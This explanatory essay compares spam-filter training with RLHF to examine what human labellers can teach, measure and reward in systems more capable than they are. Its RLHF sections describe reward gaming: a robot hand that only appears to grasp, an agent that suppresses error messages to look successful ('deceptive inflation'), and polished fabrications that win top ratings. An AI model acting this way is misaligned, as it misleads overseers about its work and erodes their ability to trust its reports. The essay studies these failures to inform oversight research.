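# Spam buttons and human labels: what people can teach, measure and reward in machines that judge better than they do

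## How a spam button trains a filter, and the problem with labellers who know less

A spam filter sorts incoming e-mail into messages a person wants and messages they don't. Early filters ran mostly on hand-written rules. Later ones learn from examples. When people press a button to report a message as spam, the program adjusts itself to sort similar messages the same way. In machine learning, a person's verdict on one example ("spam", "not spam", "answer A is better than answer B") is a label. The person who gives it is a labeller, whether a mail user, a paid rater or an expert. Developers use labels both to train systems and to score the finished ones.

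OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have also used human labels to tune chatbots' language models, based on people's judgments of which outputs are better. Many AI safety researchers expect trouble with this method once a system becomes better at a task than the people who label its work. They call the search for a remedy scalable oversight. The spam button is a good starting point because its whole training loop is small enough to work through by hand.

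### One click

In *A Plan for Spam* (August 2002), the programmer and essayist Paul Graham described a simple learning filter and proposed giving every user two delete buttons, an ordinary one and one for "delete as spam". Messages deleted as spam go into one pile and everything else goes into another. The filter splits each message into tokens, which are roughly words but also include scraps of header and formatting code, and counts how often each token occurs in each pile.

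Graham said in an interview published by USENIX, a computing association, that he had only found a variant of the idea that worked well and was easy to build. It caught on quickly. That same month, Keitt (2002), in *Spam Blocking :: Bayesian Filtering*, told the Evolution mail program's mailing list that a "mark as spam" button was "the essential ingredient".

The filter turns the counts into a probability for each token. Let b be the number of times the token occurs in the spam pile and g *twice* the number of times it occurs in the good pile. Then

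p = (b / number of spam messages) ÷ (g / number of good messages + b / number of spam messages)

Graham chose the doubling to tilt the filter towards letting mail through, because he thought that for most users losing a good message is about ten times as bad as receiving a spam. He kept every p between .01 and .99. A token with g + b below 5 counts as .4, the same as a word that is new to the filter. To judge a new message, the filter takes the fifteen tokens whose probabilities are furthest from .5. It multiplies those probabilities together, does the same with their complements (1 − p), and divides the first product by the sum of the two products. If the result is above .9, the filter classifies the message as spam.

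Here is a made-up mailbox with 100 spam messages and 100 good ones. A message arrives with only four tokens in it.

| Token | Count in good mail | Count in spam before the click | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unclaimed | 0 | 4 | .40 (too rare to count) | .99 |
| parcel | 4 | 4 | .33 | .38 |
| customs | 1 | 2 | .40 (too rare to count) | .60 |
| fee | 3 | 9 | .60 | .62 |
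| Whole message | | | .25 | .99 |

The message scores .25, so it lands in the inbox. When the user clicks "delete as spam", the spam pile grows to 101 messages and the spam count for each of the message's four tokens rises by one. If an identical message then arrives, it scores .99 and goes to the spam folder. Nearly all of the increase comes from "unclaimed", which has just appeared for the fifth time and has never appeared in good mail. Graham's own piles held about 4,000 messages each, so a single click there would usually matter far less.

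The user never had to say why the message was spam. Graham had spent about six months writing rules by hand before he tried counting, which revealed clues he had missed. For example, "ff0000", the code for bright red text, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. He reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 on his own mail and lost no good messages. So a labeller who can recognise spam can teach a filter things the labeller doesn't know.

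### Slips and habits

Users sometimes mislabel mail, and the effect on the filter depends heavily on the kind of mistake. Suppose a user subscribes to a newsletter, receives five issues, and accidentally reports one as spam. With 100 messages each in the spam and good-mail piles, the word in the newsletter's title then has a spam probability of about .11, and the filter still treats it as a sign of good mail. If instead she forgets that she subscribed and reports all five, the word's spam probability rises to .99 and the sixth issue will probably go to the spam folder.

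The slip is a random error. Because nothing in the message predicts it, correct clicks on similar messages outweigh it. The forgotten subscription is a systematic error, which the labeller repeats on the same kind of message. The filter learns this error because it cannot distinguish it from a true pattern.

*Feedback loop for spam prevention*, a Microsoft patent based on a March 2003 application, gives forgotten subscriptions as an example of how users spoil their own training data. The system it describes instead picks incoming messages at random, asks recipients who have volunteered to vote "good" or "junk", stores the votes in a database and trains a new filter on them. It includes messages that the current filter would have thrown away, because leaving them out would bias the new filter toward the old one's decisions.

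The patent also describes two checks on the voters. In cross-validation, engineers train a filter on some of the voters and look for others who often disagree with it. This catches careless voters and spammers who vote for their own mail, but not a mistake that nearly all voters share, because the filter has learned it too. The other check, mixing in test messages, catches shared mistakes, but engineers must already know which of those messages are spam.

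### From clicks to a reward model

For chatbots, the usual label is a comparison between two answers, and the standard way to train on it is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps. In the first, people read pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. In the second, developers train a separate model, called the reward model, to predict those picks. It takes in an answer and outputs a score, and training adjusts it whenever its scores make a person's actual choice look unlikely. These two steps follow the same loop as the spam filter, except that the reward model is a neural network and Graham's filter used a table of word counts.

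The remaining step has no counterpart in Graham's design. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. No person needs to read these answers, because the chatbot learns from a prediction of what a labeller would have said.

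### The argument in steps

Imagine spam so well forged that ordinary users take it for real notices from their bank, while a good filter could still spot it from technical traces in the header. Users would now leave the forgeries in the inbox, and the filter would count them as good mail. This is only an illustration, but the general argument has the same shape:

1. Training on labels pushes a system towards whatever best predicts the labels.
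2. The labels are right only as far as the labellers can tell right from wrong.
3. On some tasks systems will outperform their labellers, so there will be examples that a system could get right and the labellers get wrong.
4. The labellers' mistakes on those examples are systematic.
5. Nobody has an affordable supply of better labels for them.

It follows that, past some point, more labels from the same people stop improving the system and may make it worse.

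Few people would dispute the first two premises. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) already treats the second as a practical constraint, since it requires supervisors who know and care enough, and a way of collecting their judgements that withstands their mistakes. On the third, Lang and Forré's *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) starts from the observation that feedback becomes less reliable as systems grow more capable. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a claim close to the fifth. The speaker says that fuzzy questions, such as whether a statement is true or whether an AI agent harmed someone during a long task, have true answers, but developers usually have only stand-ins for them. Developers can pay people to answer for now, but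 the speaker expects that to stop working.

The argument depends mostly on premises 4 and 5. The newsletter example suggests that random mistakes may do little harm. Systematic mistakes would also be manageable if someone could describe them well enough to correct for them. Lang and Forré propose roughly this, by modelling what the human evaluator believes the AI did and interpreting the feedback accordingly.

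### Teaching, measuring, rewarding

The conclusion also combines three claims that need different evidence. One is that labels can no longer *teach* the distinction, so a system trained on them ends up no better than the labellers. One counterexample is enough to refute this as a general rule, and real filters have sorted mail better than the people who trained them.

Another problem is that labels can no longer *measure* which filter is better at telling spam from good mail. Suppose users have wrongly labelled the same 50 bank forgeries as good mail in a set of 1,000 test messages. A filter that gets every message right agrees with the users on 950 of them and scores 95 percent, while a filter that makes the users' 50 mistakes scores 100 percent. Anyone who chooses by score will reject the better filter. The solution is a set of gold labels, made with more care or knowledge than the ordinary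 ones, which is why the known-answer messages in Microsoft's patent matter so much. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls for the same kind of check in AI training, arguing that approval can be part of an oversight system only if someone audits it against independent measures of how good the oversight is.

The last claim is that labels *reward* whatever fools the labeller. This applies mainly to systems that produce things, and hardly at all to a filter that only sorts. Graham's filter judges messages that other people wrote, and it can't rewrite them to please the user. If it has copied a user's blind spot, the damage is limited to the messages that already happen to fall there. A chatbot, however, writes the text being judged, and RLHF makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that score highly because labellers misjudge them. A blind spot that affected one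 answer in a hundred before training can affect many more afterwards.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot hand that researchers trained to grasp an object, using verdicts from people who watched it on a flat rendering. Because these people couldn't tell a real grasp from an apparent one, the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it appeared to be grasping it. This could happen without the hand intending to deceive anyone.

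Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Amodei and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrate it with a cleaning robot. Its designer notices that offices tend to be cleaner when more bleach is used, and so rewards the robot for using bleach. The robot then pours bleach down the drain.

Spammers optimise against an e-mail filter by rewording their messages until they get through. In RLHF, the system being trained corresponds to the spammer and the reward model to the filter.

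A filter affects which mail people label. Few users look through their spam folders, and Graham warned that they would look even less as filters improved, so they may never correct a message wrongly filed there. But his training procedure doesn't reward the filter for hiding its mistakes.

### Two problems called scalable oversight

The phrase "scalable oversight" has been used for two different shortages. In the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, the shortage is of time. The person can judge the system's work correctly, but only by spending hours on it. The paper's office-cleaning robot ought to maximise something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody has that long for every training example, so designers use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The main remedy the paper discusses is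 semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system sees its true reward only some of the time and has to learn which quick signals predict it. One suggested experiment would show the reward on a random 10 percent of episodes and test whether the system can still learn nearly as fast.

By 2021 the emphasis was moving away from saving human effort. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) first presents scalable oversight as a way to reduce the need for expert feedback, then argues that for artificial general intelligence it becomes a matter of safety, because at some point people will be unable to tell whether the system is acting in their interest. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined the problem in terms of ability, as how to supervise a system that may be better than people at most of the skills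 a task requires. Supervision here includes labels, reward signals and written critiques. Some researchers now prefer the term "amplified oversight", which Bridgers, Jain and colleagues treat as a synonym in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

Whether labellers lack time or ability matters for the measuring claim. If they lack only time, a developer can pay for a few hundred careful verdicts and use them as gold labels for everything else. If nobody is able to judge, money can't produce those verdicts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that good human oversight will cost too much to apply to every action of a powerful system, so developers hand the routine judging to cheaper AI models. Those models will typically be weaker than the systems they oversee, so using them to make up for a shortage of time brings back the shortage of ability.

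It is not settled whether human reviewers will run short of time or expertise first. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compare the two definitions and argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. They know of no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

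### Yudkowsky's claim and the spam-filter reply

The best-known pessimistic statement about labellers is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022), which lists 43 reasons to expect that advanced AI will be lethal. In item 20 of the version on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". He argues that the best explanation of their verdicts therefore predicts the errors too, and that a system trained on the verdicts will find this explanation. The system can then foresee that certain bad outputs will score well. He adds elsewhere in the list that a system could also get a high reward by deceiving or replacing its operators, and that people can't work out the consequences of a much smarter system's output by inspecting it.

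Item 20 states premise 4 as a fact about people, and for some errors, like the forgotten newsletters, it is plainly true. It then draws the drastic conclusion that perfectly learning and perfectly maximising what human operators reward would kill them. That conclusion depends heavily on the word "perfectly". Actual training stops far short of that, and the penalty for drift in RLHF exists partly to keep it from going further. Researchers can run experiments on how much harm systematic errors do at ordinary levels of optimisation, but item 20 doesn't cite any.

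In forum debates about this problem, some people point to the spam filter itself as grounds for optimism. They argue that learned classifiers work well in practice and that it is hard to write spam that gets past one. They add that judging is often easier than producing, and that developers can make the reward model as capable as the system it scores. Others usually reply that such classifiers have held up because developers keep fixing them after people notice failures. Developers can't fix failures that nobody notices. In practice, they can penalize a model only for the lies they catch, and training can respond by making it lie better.

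The spam filter is good evidence against the teaching claim but much weaker evidence against the rewarding one, because the users who correct the filter can recognize spam. Graham took this ability for granted, writing that spam is easily recognizable to the recipient. Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens when the recipient can no longer make that judgment.

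## Mathematical results: what can be learned from labels that are sometimes wrong

Wrong labels do surprisingly little harm when the mistakes are random. Suppose labellers get each message wrong with probability h, whatever the message is, and a filter gets each message wrong with probability e, with no connection between the two. A developer tests the filter by counting how often it disagrees with the labels. They disagree when the filter is wrong and the label is right, which has probability e(1 − h), and when the filter is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − e)h. When both are wrong they agree, because there are only two possible verdicts, and the test counts a success. So

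measured error = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)h = h + e(1 − 2h)

If h = 5%, a perfect filter has a measured error of 5%, a filter with a true error of 1% has a measured error of 5.9%, and one with a true error of 2% has a measured error of 6.8%. All three figures are too high, but the filters are still in the right order. If a second labeller, as careful as the first, sorted the same mail, her measured error would be 9.5%, so a filter at 5.9% is more accurate than the people who label for it. A developer who knows h can solve the formula for the filter's true error.

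Label noise multiplies the true difference between two filters by 1 − 2h. At h = 40% this factor is 0.2, so a true difference of one percentage point is measured as a fifth of a point, and the developer needs far more test messages to detect it. At h = 50% the labels are random and can't be used to detect any difference.

### Learning from noisy labels

The same factor governs training. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagined a new customs official who learns to spot smugglers by searching travellers for contraband. Sometimes a search misses contraband, or finds some that was planted in an innocent person's bag. The official has a list of N candidate rules, one of them correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest search results.

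By the formula above, the correct rule disagrees with a share h of the results. A rule with a true error above some tolerance ε disagrees with more than h + ε(1 − 2h). With enough examples, chance is unlikely to hide that gap. If δ is the risk of failure that the official will accept, this many examples are enough:

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) ÷ (ε²(1 − 2h)²)

For a million candidate rules, a tolerance of 1%, a 5% risk of failure and labels that are wrong 5% of the time, m comes to about 432,000 labels. If the labels are wrong 40% of the time, m is about 8.8 million, twenty times as many, but the learner still ends up with an error of at most 1%. So when the mistakes are random, people can use labels to train a system that judges better than they do, and to measure which system is better.

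The theorem requires the correct rule to be on the list. Someone also has to find the rule with the fewest disagreements, which Angluin and Laird showed is intractable in general, though they gave a fast method for one family of logical formulas. The most important condition here is that every label has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the rest.

Real labellers find some messages harder than others. Suppose 10% of the mail is difficult, and labellers get 40% of it wrong but only 5% of the ordinary mail. A perfect filter would then have a measured error rate of 8.5%. Filter A makes mistakes on 1% of all mail, always on ordinary messages, and its measured error rate is 9.4%. Filter B makes mistakes on 2% of all mail, always on difficult messages, and its measured error rate is 8.9%. Filter B makes twice as many mistakes but gets the better score, because 40% of its mistakes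 match wrong labels, compared with 5% of Filter A's.

Uneven mistakes in the labels damage measurement before they damage teaching. The perfect filter still scores highest, so training still leads towards it if the learner can reach it. But a developer comparing two imperfect filters may already choose the worse one.

### When every labeller makes the same mistake

If labellers get some kind of message wrong more than half the time, the perfect filter no longer has the lowest error when measured against their labels. The 50 bank forgeries described earlier were the extreme case, because users accepted every one. If such a fraud makes up 2% of the mail and labellers get everything else right, the perfect filter has a measured error of 2%, while a filter that copies the labellers has an error of 0%.

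Adding more labels makes the test more likely to favour the filter that copies the labellers' mistakes. A test of only 100 messages has a 13% chance of containing no fraud that fools the labellers, and then the two filters tie. In a test of 1,000 messages, a tie is almost impossible, and the copy scores higher. Asking several people about each message doesn't fix this, because a majority vote reduces only the mistakes they make independently. If three labellers each make independent mistakes 5% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time, but when the same fraud fools all three, the majority is wrong too.

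If random slips of 5% are added to the shared mistake, the copy has a measured error of 5% and the perfect filter 6.8%. A filter with a true error of 2% also had a measured error of 6.8% when all the mistakes were random, so the developer can't tell from that score whether her filter is perfect or has a true error of 2%.

The underlying limit is that no algorithm can detect a mistake shared by all users from the messages and their labels alone. Certain bank notices could be forged and fool every user, or the same notices could be genuine and the users right to keep them. The messages and clicks would be identical in both cases, so a program that learns only from them must build the same filter in both, and that filter will be wrong in one. Telling the cases apart requires other information, such as a set of gold labels or knowledge the program already has.

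Computer scientists have also studied a harsher case, in which an adversary controls a share of the examples and can choose the most damaging ones. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Kearns and Li (1987) that, for a very wide class of problems, no learner can succeed if the adversary's share is as large as the error rate the learner is aiming for. An adversary who controls 5% of the examples can therefore keep the error above 5%, whereas random mistakes in 5% of the labels don't put any error rate out of reach. Honest labellers who share a blind spot have much the same effect on the messages that fall in it.

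### Students that beat their teachers

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text before giving them any labels for a task. This pretraining gives a model a good deal of knowledge and its own way of sorting texts into similar and different. Researchers call the source of the labels the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. When a more capable student ends up better than its teacher, they call this weak-to-strong generalisation. OpenAI researchers reported in 2023 that it happens in practice, and theorists then tried to explain it.

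Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved this inequality:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

All three quantities are average squared differences between scores, so the proof treats them as squared distances. The scoring rules the student could learn form a region that contains the true rule but not the teacher's. Training moves the student to the point in this region nearest the teacher. If the region is convex, meaning that any blend of two learnable rules is also learnable, the lines from that point to the teacher and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from student to teacher and from student to truth.

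Suppose the student cannot distinguish between ten forged bank notices, so it has to give them all the same score, where 1 means spam and 0 means good. Users marked some of them as spam and missed the rest.

| Forgeries the users caught | Student's score for all ten | Users' squared error | Disagreement | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
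| 0 of 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

If the filter blocks everything that scores above 0.5, the student in the top row catches all ten forgeries, including the two that the users missed. In the middle row, the student's squared error is well below the users', as the theorem requires, but the filter lets all ten forgeries through, while the users caught four. In the bottom row, the student agrees with the users completely, so it does no better than they do.

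*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the inequality to a measure of error better suited to classifiers and gives a training recipe based on it. It also states both limits seen in the table. A given weak teacher may produce no significant gain, and the theory doesn't link lower loss to higher accuracy.

The inequality is attractive because a developer can compute the disagreement without any gold labels. In experiments on artificial and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the student's gain closely matched the disagreement. But disagreement indicates improvement only if the student can represent the true function, since a student that is simply wrong will also disagree with its teacher. A second version of their theorem covers students that can only approximate the true function, but it adds error terms.

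The student must also be unable to imitate the teacher's mistakes. In the table, it couldn't tell the caught forgeries from the missed ones. A large network that can tell them apart may well learn to block all forgeries except the well-made ones. Its disagreement with the teacher then shrinks to zero, and the result no longer guarantees any improvement over the teacher.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) studied this second condition in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They point out that the random-error theory doesn't describe a weak model's labels, because a weak model gives the same wrong answer every time it is given the same input. Their explanation uses neighbours, such as a text and its paraphrases. Suppose a teacher mislabels 10% of the examples in some class, and 80% of those have a correctly labelled neighbour. A student that always treats neighbours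 alike, and has learned the correctly labelled examples, can't copy the teacher's mistakes on that 80%, so its error falls to 2%.

They call this property expansion and measure it with a number c, which is roughly 0.8 in the example. If α is the teacher's error rate on the class, and the student never separates neighbours, their bound is

student's error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 1.5c)

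Here the student disagrees with the teacher on 8% of the examples, so the bound is 8% − 2% = 6%. This is above the true 2% but still below the teacher's 10%.

One test of the idea used film reviews and a deliberately crude teacher. The teacher labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if it occurred less often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly and learn nothing more. Another student used a pretrained model's representation of each review's meaning. On negative reviews that the teacher had labelled, the teacher was wrong 11% of the time and this student 4%, taking the worst of five training runs. On positive reviews, the teacher was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%. Measured expansion was much lower for the positive reviews, and the bound did not guarantee improvement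 there.

In one experiment, one student corrected its teacher's mistakes on one class but kept them on the other. The difficulty for spam is that a paraphrase of a well-forged bank notice is also a well-forged bank notice. If users accept them all, most neighbours of a mislabelled message are mislabelled too, so nearby labels won't correct the student's mistakes.

Messages that contain both easy and difficult signs of spam could help. The 2024 paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* builds on the expansion result and traces the student's improvement to "overlap" examples, which contain both a pattern the teacher recognises and one that only the student can pick up. For example, users report a clumsy forgery because it misspells the bank's name, and the filter can learn to recognise the suspicious header in the same message. Whether the filter then blocks well-spelt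 forgeries depends on how many of them users have marked as good.

These results refute the teaching claim as a general rule, even for mistakes that aren't random. They don't refute it for a blind spot that covers a whole kind of example, if the student can learn the exception.

### Choosing the highest-rated answer

A system that writes its own answers can do badly even when its labellers are nearly always right. The simplest example is best-of-n selection, where a chatbot writes n answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating. This is a crude stand-in for RLHF, since both make highly rated answers more common.

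Suppose 99 answers in 100 are ordinary. Their true values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the labeller rates each one exactly right. The remaining answer in 100 is a polished fabrication, worth 0, which the labeller rates 10. The chance that a batch of n answers contains at least one fabrication is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and if it does, a fabrication gets the highest rating. Otherwise the top-rated answer is the best of n ordinary answers, worth 10n/(n + 1) on average.

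| Answers to choose from | Chance that the winner is a fabrication | Average rating of the winner | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.05 | 4.95 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.18 | 8.22 |
| 30 | 26% | 9.76 | 7.16 |
| 100 | 63% | 9.96 | 3.62 |
| 500 | 99% | 10.00 | 0.07 |

Selection increases true value at first, but true value peaks at around ten answers and then falls, while the rating keeps rising. This is a simple example of overoptimisation, and experiments with real reward models have produced curves of a similar shape. The developer would need gold labels to find the peak, because she can't locate it from the ratings alone.

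Random errors behave differently here too. Suppose the true values and the labeller's errors are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. The top-rated answer of 100 then gets half of its apparent advantage from the labeller's error. Its true value is still about 1.8 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.5 for a labeller who makes no errors, and it keeps rising as n grows. The fabrications do much more damage because the labeller's error on them is as large as the scale allows, and picking the top-rated answer favours such errors.

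The example is the strongest support so far for the claim about rewarding. It assumes only that the labeller gives top marks to convincing fabrications, that the system sometimes writes one, and that developers select strongly enough for high marks. The same labeller, who is right 99 times in 100, would be an excellent teacher for a filter. The argument is weaker if developers select only mildly, or if convincing fabrications are so rare that the system never writes one.

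### Labellers who see only part of what happened

The best-of-n example assumed a blind spot. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives one from the fact that people who rate an AI agent often see only part of what it did. It assumes that a labeller looks at the visible record, forms a belief about what happened, and prefers the record with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF ignores the labeller's belief and treats the preference as a judgement of what actually happened. Even with unlimited comparisons, it then trains the agent to maximise how good its work appears.

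In one of their examples, an agent has installed a graphics driver on a user's computer and can now install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on graphics chips. The agent can stop, try the installation normally, or try it with an extra instruction that discards error messages. The labeller sees only the log. Stopping is worth 1 in total, a successful installation 11 and a visible failure −4. A hidden failure is worth −5, because the user also dislikes having the failure hidden.

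A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and a labeller who finds nothing about CUDA in the log puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50%. She then values such a log at −2, the average of 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. An agent that hides its errors gets 11 half the time and an apparent −2 the other half, so its average appears to be 4.5 when it is actually 3.

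The table compares this with a second case, in which the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and a labeller who sees a silent log is 90% sure that the agent has hidden a failure.

| What the agent does next | Case 1: true value | Case 1: apparent value | Case 2: true value | Case 2: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
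| Installs, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case 1 the best choice is to install with errors visible, but RLHF picks the option that hides them. Lang, Foote and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. By their definition, a policy (the agent's way of choosing its actions) shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the labeller than a reference policy does and she overestimates its results by more on average. The definition doesn't require intention. In this case the average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5.

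In case 2 the agent should stop. But stopping looks very bad to a labeller this suspicious, so RLHF selects the visible installation, which fails nine times in ten and mainly shows that the agent isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, in which a policy reduces how much the labeller underestimates the results but makes the results worse by doing so. The paper compares it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

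They also proved that these two faults cover all the cases in their model when what happened fully determines the record. If the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best one doesn't look best, then the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

This theorem is a formal version of the claim about what people can reward. The labeller weighs the possibilities correctly given her beliefs, which the paper treats as a generous assumption about people, but she doesn't know how the agent behaves. If she knew its policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, she would discount a silent log by the right amount, and apparent and true value would agree on average. In practice, then, the size of the problem depends on how quickly labellers learn to recognise the tricks that training has produced. The model leaves this out because it keeps the labeller's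 beliefs fixed.

### Working out what the labeller believed

If labels are wrong because of the labeller's beliefs, a developer could try to correct for those beliefs. In case 1, the labeller is 50% suspicious of silent logs. A learning algorithm given that figure can treat her verdict on such a log as a mix of two possible outcomes. Lang, Foote and colleagues tried this with a simulated labeller in four small settings where ordinary RLHF had chosen a bad policy. The corrected method found the best policy in three of them.

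The failure occurred in case 1, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. A learner can therefore tell from the labeller's verdicts only how much she values the two kinds of success on average. It may conclude that she much prefers successes with errors suppressed, and none of her comparisons will contradict that. The paper calls what her comparisons leave undetermined the ambiguity. Case 2 has the same problem, and the researchers attribute their success there to luck. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, a small mistake about the labeller's beliefs causes only a small mistake about her values.

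Nobody can realistically write down a person's beliefs about every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré proposed in 2025 to describe beliefs by features, such as whether a piece of code runs or has a security hole. To get the labeller's rating, they multiply how much she cares about each feature by how strongly she believes it is present, then add up the results. The true value is the same sum, with her beliefs replaced by the features actually present.

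One of the paper's examples is about code review. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a labeller gives 2 points to plain code that runs, including one sample with a security hole she doesn't notice. If she has never knowingly rated code with a hole in it, her ratings are equally consistent with taking off 10 points for a hole she knows about and with adding 10, so a learner might conclude that she likes security holes.

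If the data also include a similar sample in which she does spot the hole and rates the code −8, the difference between −8 and 2 shows that she takes off 10 points for a hole. The learner can then lower the rating of the sample she misjudged to −8, although she never found the hole in it. More generally, Lang and Forré proved that ratings determine what a person values if her beliefs about the rated examples, taken together, vary enough to separate all the features that can really occur. They call such a belief model complete.

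Email users who report the forgeries they recognise have already shown that they don't want forgeries. A spam filter that learned this preference could also block the forgeries they fall for. It would treat their systematic mistakes as gaps in their knowledge instead of copying them. If this worked, it would answer both the claim about teaching and the claim about rewarding.

To use the method, somebody has to know which features the person cares about, what she believed about each example, and which features each example really had. The person couldn't judge the last of these herself. Lang and Forré show that the belief model needn't be exact, as long as it can represent everything the true one can and is still complete. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model, because researchers have found directions in such representations that correspond to concepts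 people recognise. They present this as preliminary, and their paper is purely theoretical. A developer who followed their suggestion would rely on an AI model to detect correctly that the code has a security hole, and would still need some way to check the result.

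## Measurements on real mail: spam filters compared with the people who label for them

If people's mistakes were random, a filter trained on their clicks would sort mail better than they do. To check this on real mail, researchers need labels for the same messages from ordinary people, from more careful judges, and from filters trained on the ordinary people's labels. Few people will let strangers read their mail, so in 2009 only one public collection, which came out of a criminal investigation, had both careful and ordinary labels.

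### Public votes on 92,189 messages

Investigators of the energy company Enron publicly released many of its e-mails. The organisers of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which tested spam filters from 2005 to 2007, mixed these with spam from a public archive to make a collection of 92,189 messages. The organisers defined spam as unwanted mail sent indiscriminately by someone with no current relationship to the recipient. To label the collection, they ran several existing filters over it and had human judges decide where the filters disagreed. The judges' verdicts served as gold labels.

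In *SpamOrHam*, Graham-Cumming (2006) described a website he had opened that April to let the public check these labels. ("Ham" is slang for good mail.) Each visitor saw a randomly chosen message, as a picture of how Outlook would display it and as raw text with full headers, and voted "spam", "ham" or "not sure". The site soon collected more than 207,000 votes on 81,013 messages. The votes matched the experts' labels on about 92% of the messages and were tied on 2,992. On 1,894 messages the only voter disagreed with the experts, and on 1,618 several people voted and more disagreed with the experts than agreed.

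Several voters mistook genuine marketing mail from US Airways and electronic greeting cards for spam. Many accepted a fraudulent message that claimed to come from PayPal. Boing Boing's *Spotting spam is hard for humans* (2006) also lists jokes and a sales team's discussion threads among the good messages that people often took for spam. Sometimes voters correctly judged messages that the experts had mislabelled. For example, several recognised a message to an alumni mailing list as genuine, although its gold label was spam.

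Some of the mistakes probably happened because the voters were reading other people's mail. A stranger can't know whether an Enron employee had dealings with the airline or worked in sales. Recipients would presumably do better on their own mail.

It's hard to say how much better the filters are than people. A popular claim at the time was that humans sort spam with 99.84% accuracy. jmason.ie's *The 'humans are 99.84% accurate' figure* (2004) traces it to Bill Yerazunis, who wrote a spam filter called CRM114. He had sorted the same 1,900 messages twice and found three errors. The figure therefore measures how often he agreed with himself, and any mistake he made both times counts as correct. Graham-Cumming guessed from his early results that the public got about 98% right, which turned out to be too high.

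### Filters trained on one vote per message

In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) drew two votes at random for each of the 80,476 messages that had at least two. They used one vote to train filters and the other to test them. The two votes disagreed on 8,113 messages, or 10%. If both voters make random errors at the same rate, the error formula gives a rate slightly above 5%. Cormack and Kołcz estimated it at 5.2%.

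They then ran 17 filters over the mail. Each filter had to judge a message before it received the vote, and then adjusted itself. Some filters counted words roughly as Graham's did. The researchers had altered others to make them less sensitive to wrong labels, for example by slowing their learning or by combining eight copies, each trained on an eighth of the votes.

The winner was a support vector machine, a program that looks for a boundary between spam and good mail with the widest possible margin on either side. One setting controls how much the margin can shrink to put individual training messages on the correct side. The original value of 100 strongly favours fitting every vote, including the wrong ones. Cormack and Kołcz lowered it to less than 1, a change known as stronger regularisation, so that the program could treat a stray vote as an error.

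The table compares the training votes with both versions of this filter. The researchers set the filters' cut-off between spam and good mail so that false positives and false negatives were equally common.

| Labels used for scoring | Training votes | Filter with strong regularisation | Same filter with weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second votes | 10.1% | 6.76% | 9.71% |
| Expert labels | 6.9% | 1.82% | 5.99% |
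| Labels fused from all the filters | not reported | 0.85% | 5.37% |

The comparison with the expert labels is the best evidence here that a system can learn more from labels than the labellers know. The votes differ from the expert labels on 6.9% of the mail, while the filter trained only on those votes differs on 1.82%. The filter also predicted the second voter's verdict better than the first voter did.

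The training method mattered a great deal. Both versions of the support vector machine were trained on the same votes, and the one set to fit them more closely came last among the 17 filters.

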